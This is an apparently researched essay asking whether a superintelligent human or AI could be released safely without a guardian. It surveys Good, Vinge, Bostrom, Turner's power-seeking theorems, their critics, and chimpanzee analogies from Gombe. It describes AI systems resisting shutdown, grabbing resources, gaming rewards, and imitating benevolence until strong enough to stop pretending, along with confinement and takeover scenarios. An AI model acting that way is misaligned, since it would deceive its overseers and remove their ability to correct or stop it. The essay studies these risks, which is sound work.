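# Can a superintelligent human or AI be released safely without a guardian protecting everyone else?

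## What does the question mean, and where does it come from?

Some writers on artificial intelligence and human enhancement think a mind far more intelligent than any human would endanger everyone else as soon as it was free to act. They argue that nobody should release such a mind unless something equally capable is already protecting everyone else. They say this about superintelligent people as well as machines, for much the same reasons. Other writers reject the claim for different reasons. Some expect such a mind to be benign, or think its makers could ensure that it was. Others think intelligence gives much less power than the claim assumes, or trust laws, rivals and an off switch to limit the damage.

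No superintelligent human or AI exists yet, so nobody can settle the dispute by experiment. Writers on the question rely on arguments, analogies and some evidence from weaker systems, and much depends on how they define their terms.

### The terms

A *superintelligence* is a mind, biological or artificial, that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to shape the later debate, used a slightly stricter definition. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) described a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". He included creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning, so a chess program does not qualify however well it plays. The definition does not require consciousness. Muehlhauser and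 Salamon (2012) point out that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, and they give chess programs as a small example of something that pursues a goal without any inner life.

An *enhanced human* is a person whose intelligence has been raised by genetic, surgical, computational or other means. Bostrom's list of ways to improve an individual's thinking includes education and training, infant nutrition, sleep, memory drugs, genetic selection, genetic engineering, and outside aids such as spreadsheets. Most of these would make people somewhat cleverer, which raises no special problem. The question here is about enhanced humans who are superintelligent.

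An *emulation*, a working copy of a particular human brain that runs on a computer, falls between the human and the machine. In Bostrom's description, technicians would scan a brain slice by slice and use software to turn the images into a detailed three-dimensional map of its neurons and their connections. They would then add computational models of how the basic elements behave and run the result on a large enough computer. If this worked, the emulation would start with that person's memories and character. It would also have some advantages that Bostrom ascribes to machine minds, since its owner could copy it and run it much faster than a brain. Bostrom says an artificial neuron could run a million times as fast as a biological one.

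*Release* means letting an agent act in the world without a person approving each step. *Confinement* means letting it act only through channels that its keepers control. An AI is confined if a person reads every answer it produces before anyone or anything acts on it. If its owners give it a bank account, an internet connection and a standing instruction, they have released it, even if they still check on it every week. Somebody has to decide to release an AI, but an enhanced human starts out released, because a free adult needs nobody's approval to act. Confining that person would look a lot like imprisonment.

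*Grave harm* here means mass death, or everyone else permanently losing any say over their own future. Even brilliant fraud does not count.

A *guardian* is an agent or body able to detect and stop a superintelligence that is about to do grave harm. It needs both abilities, because detection alone could only warn the victims. A guardian doesn't have to be an AI, and it could be one entity or many. Even an ordinary police force would qualify if it had both abilities. People who call for a guardian think no ordinary police force would, so they think someone has to build or appoint one before the superintelligence is released.

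### Faster minds and better minds

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, distinguished two things that are often both called "superintelligence". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called one of them *weak superhumanity*, meaning a humanlike mind that runs faster. His example is a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. One second for them gives it eleven and a half days to think, and one day gives it more than 2,700 years. It would still have only thoughts that a human could have had, given enough time.

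*Strong superhumanity* is a better kind of mind, whatever its speed. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, so he used a dog as an example. He imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would ever amount to a single human insight. At a million-fold speed-up, the thousand years would take about nine hours. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. The exception matters because it attributes the difference between dog and human to how the mind is built, which extra time does not change. Bostrom later made a similar distinction between the speed of machine minds and their "qualitative" advantages, meaning better architectures and better ways of learning. He thought these advantages were harder to predict and possibly more important.

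Weakly and strongly superhuman minds would be hard to supervise for different reasons. People could in principle follow every step a weakly superhuman mind took, given its records, enough staff and enough years, but they would finish too late to intervene. A strongly superhuman mind might take steps that no human reviewer could follow at all. Either kind could be a human or a machine. A sped-up emulation is weakly superhuman, at least at first, whereas a genetically enhanced person might be strongly superhuman without thinking any faster than other people. Vinge believed that most speculation about superintelligence rested on the weak model and that the strong model was a better guide to what would follow. He did not think the weak kind was harmless, though, and he used the example of a mind that was only faster than a human's to argue that confinement would fail.

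### How the worry developed

The fear that machines might displace their makers is older than computers. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and would eventually become "the inferior race". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing raised the question of control. Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", and said that even then we would "feel greatly humbled" as a species. He made the remark in passing and did not consider what a machine might do about being switched off.

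The argument in its modern form comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

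The condition is strange because Good expected the machine itself to provide the instructions for controlling it, so people would have to trust it before they could check it independently. His paper opens with the statement that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine, so the debate about controlling superintelligence grew out of a plea to build it soon. In 1959 he had written that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and he argued for an association devoted to the subject, but nobody founded one for at least another twenty years.

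Vinge quoted Good's argument in 1993 and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would be nobody's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also widened the subject by naming four ways a greater-than-human intellect might arise: in a computer, in a large network together with its users, through a very close link between a person and a computer, or through biological improvement of the human brain. He treated all four as routes to one event, the Singularity, so the debate has since included humans with amplified intelligence, a route that also made Vinge uneasy.

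The same paper contains an early hint of the hopeful answer. Vinge recalled a "Meta-Golden Rule" of Good's, though he could not find the source, that one should treat one's inferiors as one would like to be treated by one's superiors. He found the idea wonderful, but said most of his friends did not believe in it because it is hard to explain what the stronger party gains from it. According to the history of the field in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who also expected the Singularity, was much more optimistic than Vinge about people's ability to control human-level AI.

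For the next decade or so, the subject was debated mostly on mailing lists and blogs by transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human abilities beyond their present limits. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* dates the first AI safety organisations, which had close ties to transhumanism, to between 2000 and 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky formed the Singularity Institute in 2000. Its aim, according to *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion. Bostrom became the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. The first detailed ideas for a guardian, including Yudkowsky's "Sysop" and Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", also came from these circles.

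An exchange from January 2011 shows the opposing positions. Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute had published a blog post that called the Singularity the single biggest threat to humanity. He described a higher intelligence as "a tremendous threat/opportunity to the lesser intelligences", whose survival would then depend on its whims. He argued that powerful AIs could ruin human lives by accident, without malice, if they didn't take human preferences into account, because nothing about those preferences can compel any type of mind to respect them.

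Two replies appeared on 21 January. In *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, Munkittrick (2011) objected that an AI has no hands. It might wreck communications networks, but mines, factories and power stations need people, and he could not see how an AI would manage without them. In *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (World of Weird Things, 2011), the programmer Greg Fish said that people can always turn a machine off unless somebody has written special instructions that let it resist. A reader commenting on Munkittrick's essay argued that only the AI's motivation matters, and that designers choose this when they build the AI rather than discover it afterwards. Another reader disputed the point about hands, arguing that an AI loose on the internet could make money there and pay people to do the physical work.

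Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the discussion to a much larger public. It describes how superintelligence might arise, argues that the default outcome would probably be catastrophic, and then examines strategies for avoiding that outcome. In a reply also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) summarised the policy that followed from Bostrom's argument as heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps to the point of restricting the work to a small set of government-approved researchers.

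### Three ways a release could be safe

Muehlhauser and Helm, writing in 2012, put the danger as a conditional. If a self-improving AI became so much more powerful than humans that they could not stop it from achieving its goals, and if its goals differed from theirs, the result could be disastrous. The sentence has several conditions in it, and a release without a guardian could be safe if any of them failed:

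- **The agent will not do grave harm.** It may care about people, or its designers may have given it suitable motives, or it may see some advantage in leaving others alone. Freedom from malice is not enough here, given Anissimov's point about harm through indifference.
- **The agent cannot do grave harm.** It may want to and still lack the means, because the physical world is slow or depends on human labour, or because some problems do not yield to cleverness.
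- **Others stop it in time.** Courts, police, armies, engineers with access to the power supply, or rivals with purposes of their own may step in before the harm is done. No one has to appoint a guardian for this to work.

How much time everyone else has to prepare depends on how quickly the superintelligence arrives. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow case in which AIs reach the level of an average person and then take fifty years to overtake the smartest people, who use that time to repeatedly test the programming and build institutions. In Bostrom's fastest case, a machine that improves itself goes from roughly human level to radical superintelligence within weeks or even hours, which is too little time for most legislatures to hold a hearing.

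Any one of the three would suffice. An agent that is reliably benign can be as powerful as it likes, and an agent with no means of doing grave harm can be as hostile as it likes. So the case for a guardian has to defeat all three, whereas a defender of unguarded release needs to make only one of them good. In terms of probability:

P(grave harm) = P(the agent takes a harmful course) × P(it is able to carry the course through, if nobody interferes) × P(nobody stops it)

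Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. If all three were one half, the chance of disaster would be one in eight, which is lower than any single factor suggests but still far too high to accept. The second and third factors are also likely to rise together, because an agent able to do grave harm is probably good at avoiding notice, so a critic cannot treat them as independent safeguards. This calculation covers a single release, and the risk grows with repetition. If each release carried a one in a hundred risk, a hundred independent releases would give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

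A release can also turn out well without having been safe. A benign superintelligence would do no harm even if its makers had decided to release it by tossing a coin. To call the release safe, they would need good reason beforehand to think that at least one of the three conditions held. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone could have good reason to think this about a mind more capable than their own.

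As of October 2026, no superintelligent human or AI exists. AI systems outperform human experts in some fields, such as chess and, more recently, parts of mathematics, but no system does so in nearly all fields. Nobody has emulated a human brain or enhanced a person to a superintelligent level. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if a greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

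## Is great intelligence dangerous in itself, whatever its owner wants?

Releasing a superintelligent agent without a guardian would be safe if people had good reason to trust it not to do grave harm. Those who doubt that people could have such a reason often blame intelligence itself. They may mean that intelligence produces harmful aims, so that a mind begins to want mastery over others as it gets cleverer. Or they may mean that intelligence makes almost any aims harmful to others, including aims that nobody would call wicked. Science fiction usually relies on the first idea. The writers who worry most about superintelligence mostly reject it and defend only the second.

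The two claims were confused in a 2017 dispute. Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of the magazine *Skeptic*, argued that AI does not threaten human survival. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had complained that stories of AI takeover project an alpha-male psychology onto intelligence. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," Pinker wrote. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, answered that no serious expert expects an evil superintelligence. Pinker's sentence is a premise of the argument he was attacking, because if intelligence brings no aims with it, a superintelligence won't be kind just because it is intelligent, even if it has no wish to dominate.

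### From indifference to harm

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence and final goals are independent. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, argue that artificial minds can have any combination of intelligence and motivation, because a search for the best plan can serve any goal. A route-finding program, for instance, will direct an ambulance or a burglar. As evidence from humans, they note that some clever people are immoral and some dull people are thoroughly decent. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, writes that under the thesis a mind of any intelligence might want only to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

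The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't imply that someone who tries to build a helpful assistant is just as likely to end up with a paperclip-maker. Gallow thinks it reasonable to suspect that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something random. He sets this suspicion aside to see how far Bostrom's argument gets without it, but much of the later disagreement comes back to it.

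Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that a few instrumental goals would help with almost any final goal. Bostrom listed five: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, acquiring better technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose final goal is to calculate the digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, and more still if it has extra computers.

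Keeping one's goals is on the list because an agent that comes to want something else will stop working for what it wants now. In an example from Yudkowsky and colleagues, Gandhi refuses a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. Some philosophers dispute this item. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, 2025), written with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality in the pursuit of goals does not require an agent to preserve them.

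An AI could harm people without being hostile to them. People need scarce resources to survive, and Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that an AI may have other uses for those resources. They imagine an AI able to harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If using that energy for something other than supporting human life served its goals better, people would be unlikely to survive. Muehlhauser and Bostrom add that such an AI would also treat people as a threat to its plans, because it would know that they object to losing these resources.

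In the extracts Munkittrick quoted from his 2011 post, Anissimov argued that people overestimate how robust they are. If an AI indifferent to humans altered the atmosphere for some purpose of its own, or changed surface temperatures by more than a few dozen degrees, everyone would die even though the AI never aimed to kill anyone. He thought people overlook this because they are "programmed" to take one another's preferences deeply into account, and so assume that any advanced mind would do the same. In his view, common-sense morality is much more complicated than it looks, and a machine will lack it unless someone does the hard work of putting it in.

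Torres makes the same point with ants. Builders who put up a suburb destroy ant colonies without hating ants. They are more powerful than the ants and want something else.

The ant comparison shows that indifference can kill, but the ants died only because the builders' project happened to need the ground where they lived. Similarly, Anissimov explained why nothing in an AI's aims might stop it from altering the atmosphere, but not why its aims would lead it to do so. To support the claim that a superintelligence would be dangerous with almost any aims, someone would have to show that a wide range of goals leads to the same grasping behaviour.

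### Nine agents in ten

The best-known attempt to prove something of this kind is a set of theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The theorems apply to agents that always choose the best available course of action for their goal, whatever that goal is.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. One switches it off for good. The other opens a room with nine doors, and the agent can go through any one of them and stay there. If the agent's values for these ten outcomes are drawn independently at random from the same range, each outcome is equally likely to be the one it values most. So one such agent in ten will switch itself off, and nine in ten will choose the room. Those nine don't need a survival instinct, because each has to stay on to reach the outcome it wants.

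Turner and colleagues prove the general result without assuming that values are drawn at random. They start with any set of values and consider every way of shuffling those values among the outcomes. With ten outcomes and ten different values, "off" gets the highest value in one tenth of the shuffles. The theorem applies to two options when the futures available under one include a relabelled copy of those available under the other, and the agent has no other way to reach those futures. At least as many shuffles then favour the option with more futures as favour the one with fewer.

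They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over those goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, and V* is the total reward that the best course of action would bring from there. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over possible goals. Subtracting R(s), the reward for the present state, leaves out what the agent gets for where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that has been switched off has power 1/2, the average value of one random outcome. An agent that can choose between two lasting outcomes has power 2/3, and one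 that can choose among nine has 9/10.

The video game Pac-Man is a larger example. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one fixed state, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. For most ways of assigning rewards to these states, the best policy avoids immediate death, even though most of these reward schemes look nothing like the game's real scoring. Turner and colleagues infer that an agent of this kind would generally stop its designers from switching it off if it could. They also conjecture that such agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else in their environment.

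The result is not true by definition, because the best action for a goal is not always the one that leads to more power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small environment where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first action is the best choice for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged limits to their results. The results apply to optimal agents, and real learned systems are rarely optimal. They had no formal account of when an agent that seeks power will disempower others. Designers also usually try to specify a good reward, so a real system's goals are not chosen at random, although Turner and colleagues thought it might be hard to find rewards that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

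### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the argument that great intelligence leads to disaster conflates claims of very different strength. Power may be useful for most goals, but it's a further claim that most intelligent agents will pursue it, and a much stronger one that they will pursue it until they have permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow makes a similar point about becoming a billionaire, which would help him but isn't worth the time it would take.

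A common reply is that a superintelligence could acquire power with only minor drawbacks. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be minor has already assumed something about what the agent wants. The orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out such assumptions.

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems themselves is that they suggest an agent will resist being switched off, but don't show that it will be set on disempowering people. Its resistance would matter a great deal if it already had that aim. An agent that wants to save whales also gains power, in Turner's sense, by staying on, and it may use that power to save whales.

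Another objection is that the result depends on how one counts outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If ninety-one sheep-counting states replaced "off" in the example with the buttons, random valuation would send ninety-one agents in a hundred to count sheep and only nine to the room. One could reply that a sensible agent would value the sheep-counting states alike because they are nearly the same, and Thorstad has considerable sympathy with that reply. But if an agent's behaviour depends on what the states are like and hardly at all on how many there are, we can learn little from counting states about whether it will avoid being switched off.

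Thorstad's remaining objection seems to me the most damaging. He argues that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about what the agent will do. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. We could swap those two values on paper, and if we added blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime. That doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and not from shuffling. A machine's values likewise come from training. The "nine in ten" figure describes a population of agents with random goals, which nobody intends to build.

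Gallow is more generous and grants that the agent's desires are random. His imagined agents may care about anything, including the act of choosing. He proves that in a single decision between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either. But he does find three biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires and towards actions that allow more choices later. The bias towards more choices vindicates the button example. In Gallow's version, an agent is offered a different prize each day until it takes one, and an agent with random desires will very probably turn down the first.

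He doubts that any of these biases leads to catastrophe. An agent that prefers to have more choices won't necessarily prefer safety. In one of his examples, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent that prefers to have later choices would lean towards the roulette. A world without people might also contain fewer choices, because deliberating agents tend to force decisions on one another. And an action can be more likely than any of the alternatives and still be very unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

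Gallow also shows that in a single decision with *n* possible actions, an agent with random desires has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any particular one. With four actions, that is at least one chance in eight. If one of the four were catastrophic, nobody should release an agent with random desires, even if it had no bias towards power. The bound soon becomes tiny as the number of actions grows, but the critics' reassurance still depends on the agent's aims being far from random.

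Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a common instrumental goal, but thinks the claim may have limited use for prediction, since an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AIs may want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. They compare such AIs to nation-states, which seek power but need not destroy all their competitors, partly because a state may give at least modest weight to the welfare of foreigners. The comparison works only if the AI gives modest weight to human welfare, so it assumes something about what the AI would value.

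### Would a wiser mind be a better one?

Some people expect a superintelligent mind to value people because it is intelligent. Moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, can make the strongest case for this. If cruelty is a mistake, a mind that reasons better than any human should be less likely to make it, just as a better mathematician makes fewer errors in arithmetic. On this view, the mind also couldn't recognize the mistake and make it anyway, because fully understanding what another creature's suffering is like means having some reason to prevent it, and a perfectly rational mind acts on its reasons. Clever but immoral humans don't refute this, since a realist can say that none of them understood enough.

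Muehlhauser and Bostrom dismiss the supposed link between intelligence and morality as "sheer anthropomorphism". That seems too quick a reply to moral realists, whose argument is about reasons, not human psychology. A better reply is that the argument needs three things to be true: moral facts exist, greater intelligence would discover them, and whoever discovers them will act on them. The third is the hardest to believe of a machine. A planner can predict exactly how people will suffer, and use the prediction, without counting the suffering against any plan. Philosophers have long argued about whether moral belief motivates by itself without settling the question, so a laboratory that relied on one side of that argument to release a superintelligence would not have good reason to call the release safe.

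Even if the realist is right, a morally perfect mind might not side with us. Muehlhauser and Bostrom mention people who ask what right we would have to protest if a more moral machine declined to respect our primitive values, and the roboticist Hans Moravec suggested thinking of the robots that replaced humanity as its "mind children". Whatever their ethical merit, these views offer no protection to the people replaced. Muehlhauser and Bostrom do agree with this side of the debate that builders should leave room for moral progress, since we would regard it as a tragedy if the ancient Greeks had fixed their own values in a machine for good.

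### Aims that come from training

The more practical optimists expect AI to learn morality from its training, so that nobody has to write it in code, which Anissimov feared would be necessary. Modern language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people value and why.

Thorstad reports that smaller trained systems have often acquired aims their designers did not intend. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when placed in an environment full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A third learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and caused deforestation when it was moved elsewhere. Thorstad argues that these systems were simple and that none of their errors comes close to the kind that would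 disempower humanity.

Thorstad also ran a small test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he describes as far from the best. He adapted a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim and asked what it would do. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, it refused, on the grounds that the goal was to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm. It also rejected collecting keys and ignoring the chests when he asked about that.

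The test shows that the model understood the purpose of the instruction, unlike Russell's imaginary machine. But it is weak evidence about aims, because one model answered a few questions in a conversation where nothing depended on the answers. Russell's example was also well known, so it may have been in the model's training data. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, and such an AI would have given the same reply.

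The computer scientist Bengio writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that a system may understand what people want without doing it. He adds that it is hard to be sure a machine has understood. Societies have spent centuries trying to state their intentions in law, and corporations still find loopholes.

An obedient system may also take its aims from a person who wants something terrible. Bengio's rough formula for the risk therefore includes two ways a capable AI could get a catastrophic goal. Somebody could give it one deliberately, with probability P_B, or somebody's instructions could produce one by mistake, with probability P_C. He puts the chance of at least one of these at 1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C), which would be 19 per cent if each had a probability of 10 per cent. Better training could lower the chance of a mistake without reducing the chance of deliberate misuse.

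### How imperfect do the aims have to be?

None of this supports the idea that intelligence produces harmful aims. The claim that it makes almost any aims harmful is also too strong, because a superintelligence that gave enough weight to people's lives and freedom would not sacrifice them to get computers. Torres thinks the margin for error is very small and compares it to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not reach someone 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted. Thorstad's counterexample is a machine that values people drinking green tea slightly too much, so its values are wrong but nobody needs to fear it.

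Both can be right, because some errors become more dangerous as ability grows and others don't. Thorstad calls the dangerous case *rapid swamping*, in which an agent could achieve so much of some goal that the goal outweighs everything it loses by disempowering people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent values each unit of some product at 1 and people's control over their own future at a trillion. If pushing people aside would gain it at most a billion units, it will sincerely choose to leave them alone. If it becomes able to gain a thousand trillion units, the gain is worth a thousand times as much to it as people's control, so it will push them aside even though its values haven't changed. If those values had included a limit on how much the product could matter in total, the extra ability would have done no harm.

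So great intelligence is dangerous only when it is joined to aims with the wrong kind of flaw. Even so, it is hard to establish an agent's good character before releasing it. The agent in the example would have passed every honest test of its behaviour while it was weak, because its values gave it no reason to behave badly then.

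## What does the comparison with chimpanzees show?

If nobody can be sure beforehand that a superintelligence has harmless aims, safety depends largely on whether everyone else could protect themselves from one with harmful aims. Writers who doubt this often point to chimpanzees, which are clever and very strong but live in forests whose future depends on human decisions.

People compare humans with chimpanzees to make at least three arguments, which are easy to confuse. The first is that humans would be to a superintelligence what chimpanzees are to humans, and so could not bargain with it. In the second, a single chimpanzee acquires a technology that the rest of its group lacks, and the group cannot restrain it. The third is that humans are primates whose weapons have advanced faster than their judgement, so a more intelligent human would be no safer than existing ones.

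The story about the technology is the easiest to test, because something like it happened.

### Mike and the kerosene cans

Jane Goodall began studying wild chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, in 1960. Quammen (2014), in *Gombe Family Album*, asked her about Mike, a male who rose to the top of his group in 1964. At the start, eleven males ranked above him. He had lost two canine teeth and was no longer young. J.B. (2013), who retells the story from Goodall's book *In the Shadow of Man*, adds that he was small and that higher-ranking males continually threatened and attacked him.

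Male chimpanzees compete for rank with charging displays, in which they shake branches and throw rocks. Mike used an empty four-gallon kerosene can in a display and found that it made a loud noise. The others ran out of his way. He learned to kick and hit three cans ahead of him as he charged. Goodall remembered him charging at five males he normally feared, including Goliath, who held the top rank. They ran away, and when Mike sat down afterwards, they came and groomed him. He reached the top rank in about four months.

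Most males display when they are excited or frustrated, but Goodall wrote that Mike seemed almost to plan his displays, "one might say, in cold blood" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to the book). According to *A Hairy Mirror*, Time's review of the book, Mike challenged Goliath directly, and the two displayed at each other until Goliath lost his nerve.

Some of the cans hit Goodall and her equipment, so she removed the cans from the camp. Mike used her camera tripod and crockery cabinet instead. He was clearly the dominant male by then, and he kept his rank without the cans. According to J.B., he held it for six years. He went on displaying often, and he attacked lower-ranking males, females and youngsters.

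This is fairly good evidence for the argument. One individual understood a tool that the others did not, and eleven higher-ranking males failed to stop him. Only the humans could have disarmed him at the start, because the cans were theirs. They acted after he had already won, when they were in danger themselves. He then found substitutes among the things they had left within reach. But Goodall was not trying to put Goliath back on top, so the episode is little evidence of what a determined guardian could have done.

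But the cans helped Mike make noise and gave him very little force. Five healthy males could almost certainly have beaten one ageing male with missing teeth, and he won because they never found out that they could. A real weapon works even on opponents who understand it. Mike also did nothing close to grave harm. He took the top rank, which some other male would have held if he hadn't.

Chimpanzees are also quite good at restraining a stronger male. According to the Jane Goodall Institute (2018), an alpha male keeps his place with the help of a coalition, and a rival coalition may overthrow him. Humphrey, an alpha male at Gombe, was large and frightened the others by throwing rocks. Anne Pusey, who worked there in the 1970s, recalls in Quartz's *The most violent chimp war of all time was about the same* that he could intimidate his rivals Charlie and Hugh separately, but tended to avoid them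 when they were together. Even Figan, whom Goodall called the most intelligent chimpanzee she had known, took the top rank with his brother's support. After his brother died, a coalition of males could dominate him for a time.

So a technology that the others lack isn't always enough, because they can make up for it with numbers, and they may also copy it. Goodall and Hamburg (1975), in *Chimpanzee Behavior as a Model for the Behavior of Early Man*, describe how three juveniles at Gombe began using sticks to prise open boxes of bananas, and more and more of the group took this up. One female, who had only watched from the bushes, used a stick on her first visit to the boxes. A superintelligence would keep its advantage longer if other people could not see or understand its methods.

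Figan hid his plan. He and another male, Evered, both learned to unlatch Goodall's banana box, but only Figan understood that if he opened it in front of higher-ranking males, he would have to give up the bananas. Goodall watched him sit with a foot on the handle, looking around casually, until the other males left. Once he waited more than half an hour. The group could have taken the bananas from him, but it didn't because it saw nothing suspicious. The same patience would work against a guardian that was strong but could not detect hidden plans.

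Restraint can also come too late to protect the victims. In the four-year conflict known as the Gombe Chimpanzee War, eight adult males from one community killed all six males of another and gained its territory. They quickly lost it to a bigger group with more males. The killers and their victims had belonged to a single community a few years earlier, so a difference in intelligence isn't needed to explain the killings.

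### Old habits and new weapons

Goodall and Hamburg suggest that humans inherit, through both genes and culture, a readiness to learn behaviour that served early humans well. Some of that behaviour may not suit today's problems. The argument that humans are dangerously armed primates starts from this idea.

Goodall and Hamburg also describe something like a small arms race. When chimpanzees and baboons competed for bananas at Gombe, the chimpanzees often threw rocks. Over three years, more of them took up throwing, and they started choosing larger and potentially more dangerous rocks. Chimpanzees can learn to use bigger rocks in three years, but their inherited temperament can't change nearly that fast. Humans have gone from spears to nuclear weapons in a few thousand years, which is also very little time for evolution.

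The comparison with chimpanzees raises a reasonable worry about an enhanced human, who might have the alpha-male psychology that Pinker complained of in stories about machines. Extra intelligence would not necessarily remove it. The argument is much weaker for an AI, which has no primate ancestors, although an AI that learns from human writing may pick up some human habits.

But primates inherit restraint as well as aggression. Frodo, a very large male who held the top rank at Gombe for five years, bullied people as well as chimpanzees, usually by pushing them. Goodall told Quammen that she three times, and a videographer twice, stood on a slope above rocks where one of Frodo's usual pushes would have killed them. He stopped short each time. He had the power to kill and did not want to use it, so power alone does not make a creature lethal. However, Goodall could only learn this by standing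 where he could have killed her.

### Apes and two-year-olds

The argument about bargaining compares whole species. Muehlhauser and Bostrom write that humans might be no more able to negotiate with a superintelligent AI or its descendants than chimpanzees are to negotiate with humans. They place human intelligence far below the highest level that physics allows. Stuart Russell makes the same point with gorillas in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now survive only as far as humans let them.

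Both versions assume that humans have power over apes because humans are more intelligent, and that something more intelligent than humans would have similar power over humans. Psychologists have tested part of the first assumption.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. They wanted to decide between two explanations of what makes human minds different. If humans simply have more general intelligence, with better memory, faster learning and sounder inference, the children should lead by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans have instead evolved special skills for learning from one another, children this young should lead on social tasks but do no better than the apes on tasks with physical objects.

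The battery had sixteen tasks and took each participant three to five hours, spread over several days. Ten tasks dealt with space, quantities and causes. The other six dealt with other minds and required participants to copy a solution, communicate, or work out what someone was looking at or trying to do. The percentages of correct responses, including those for some individual tasks, were as follows.

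| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Following a reward when its location changes | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
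| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

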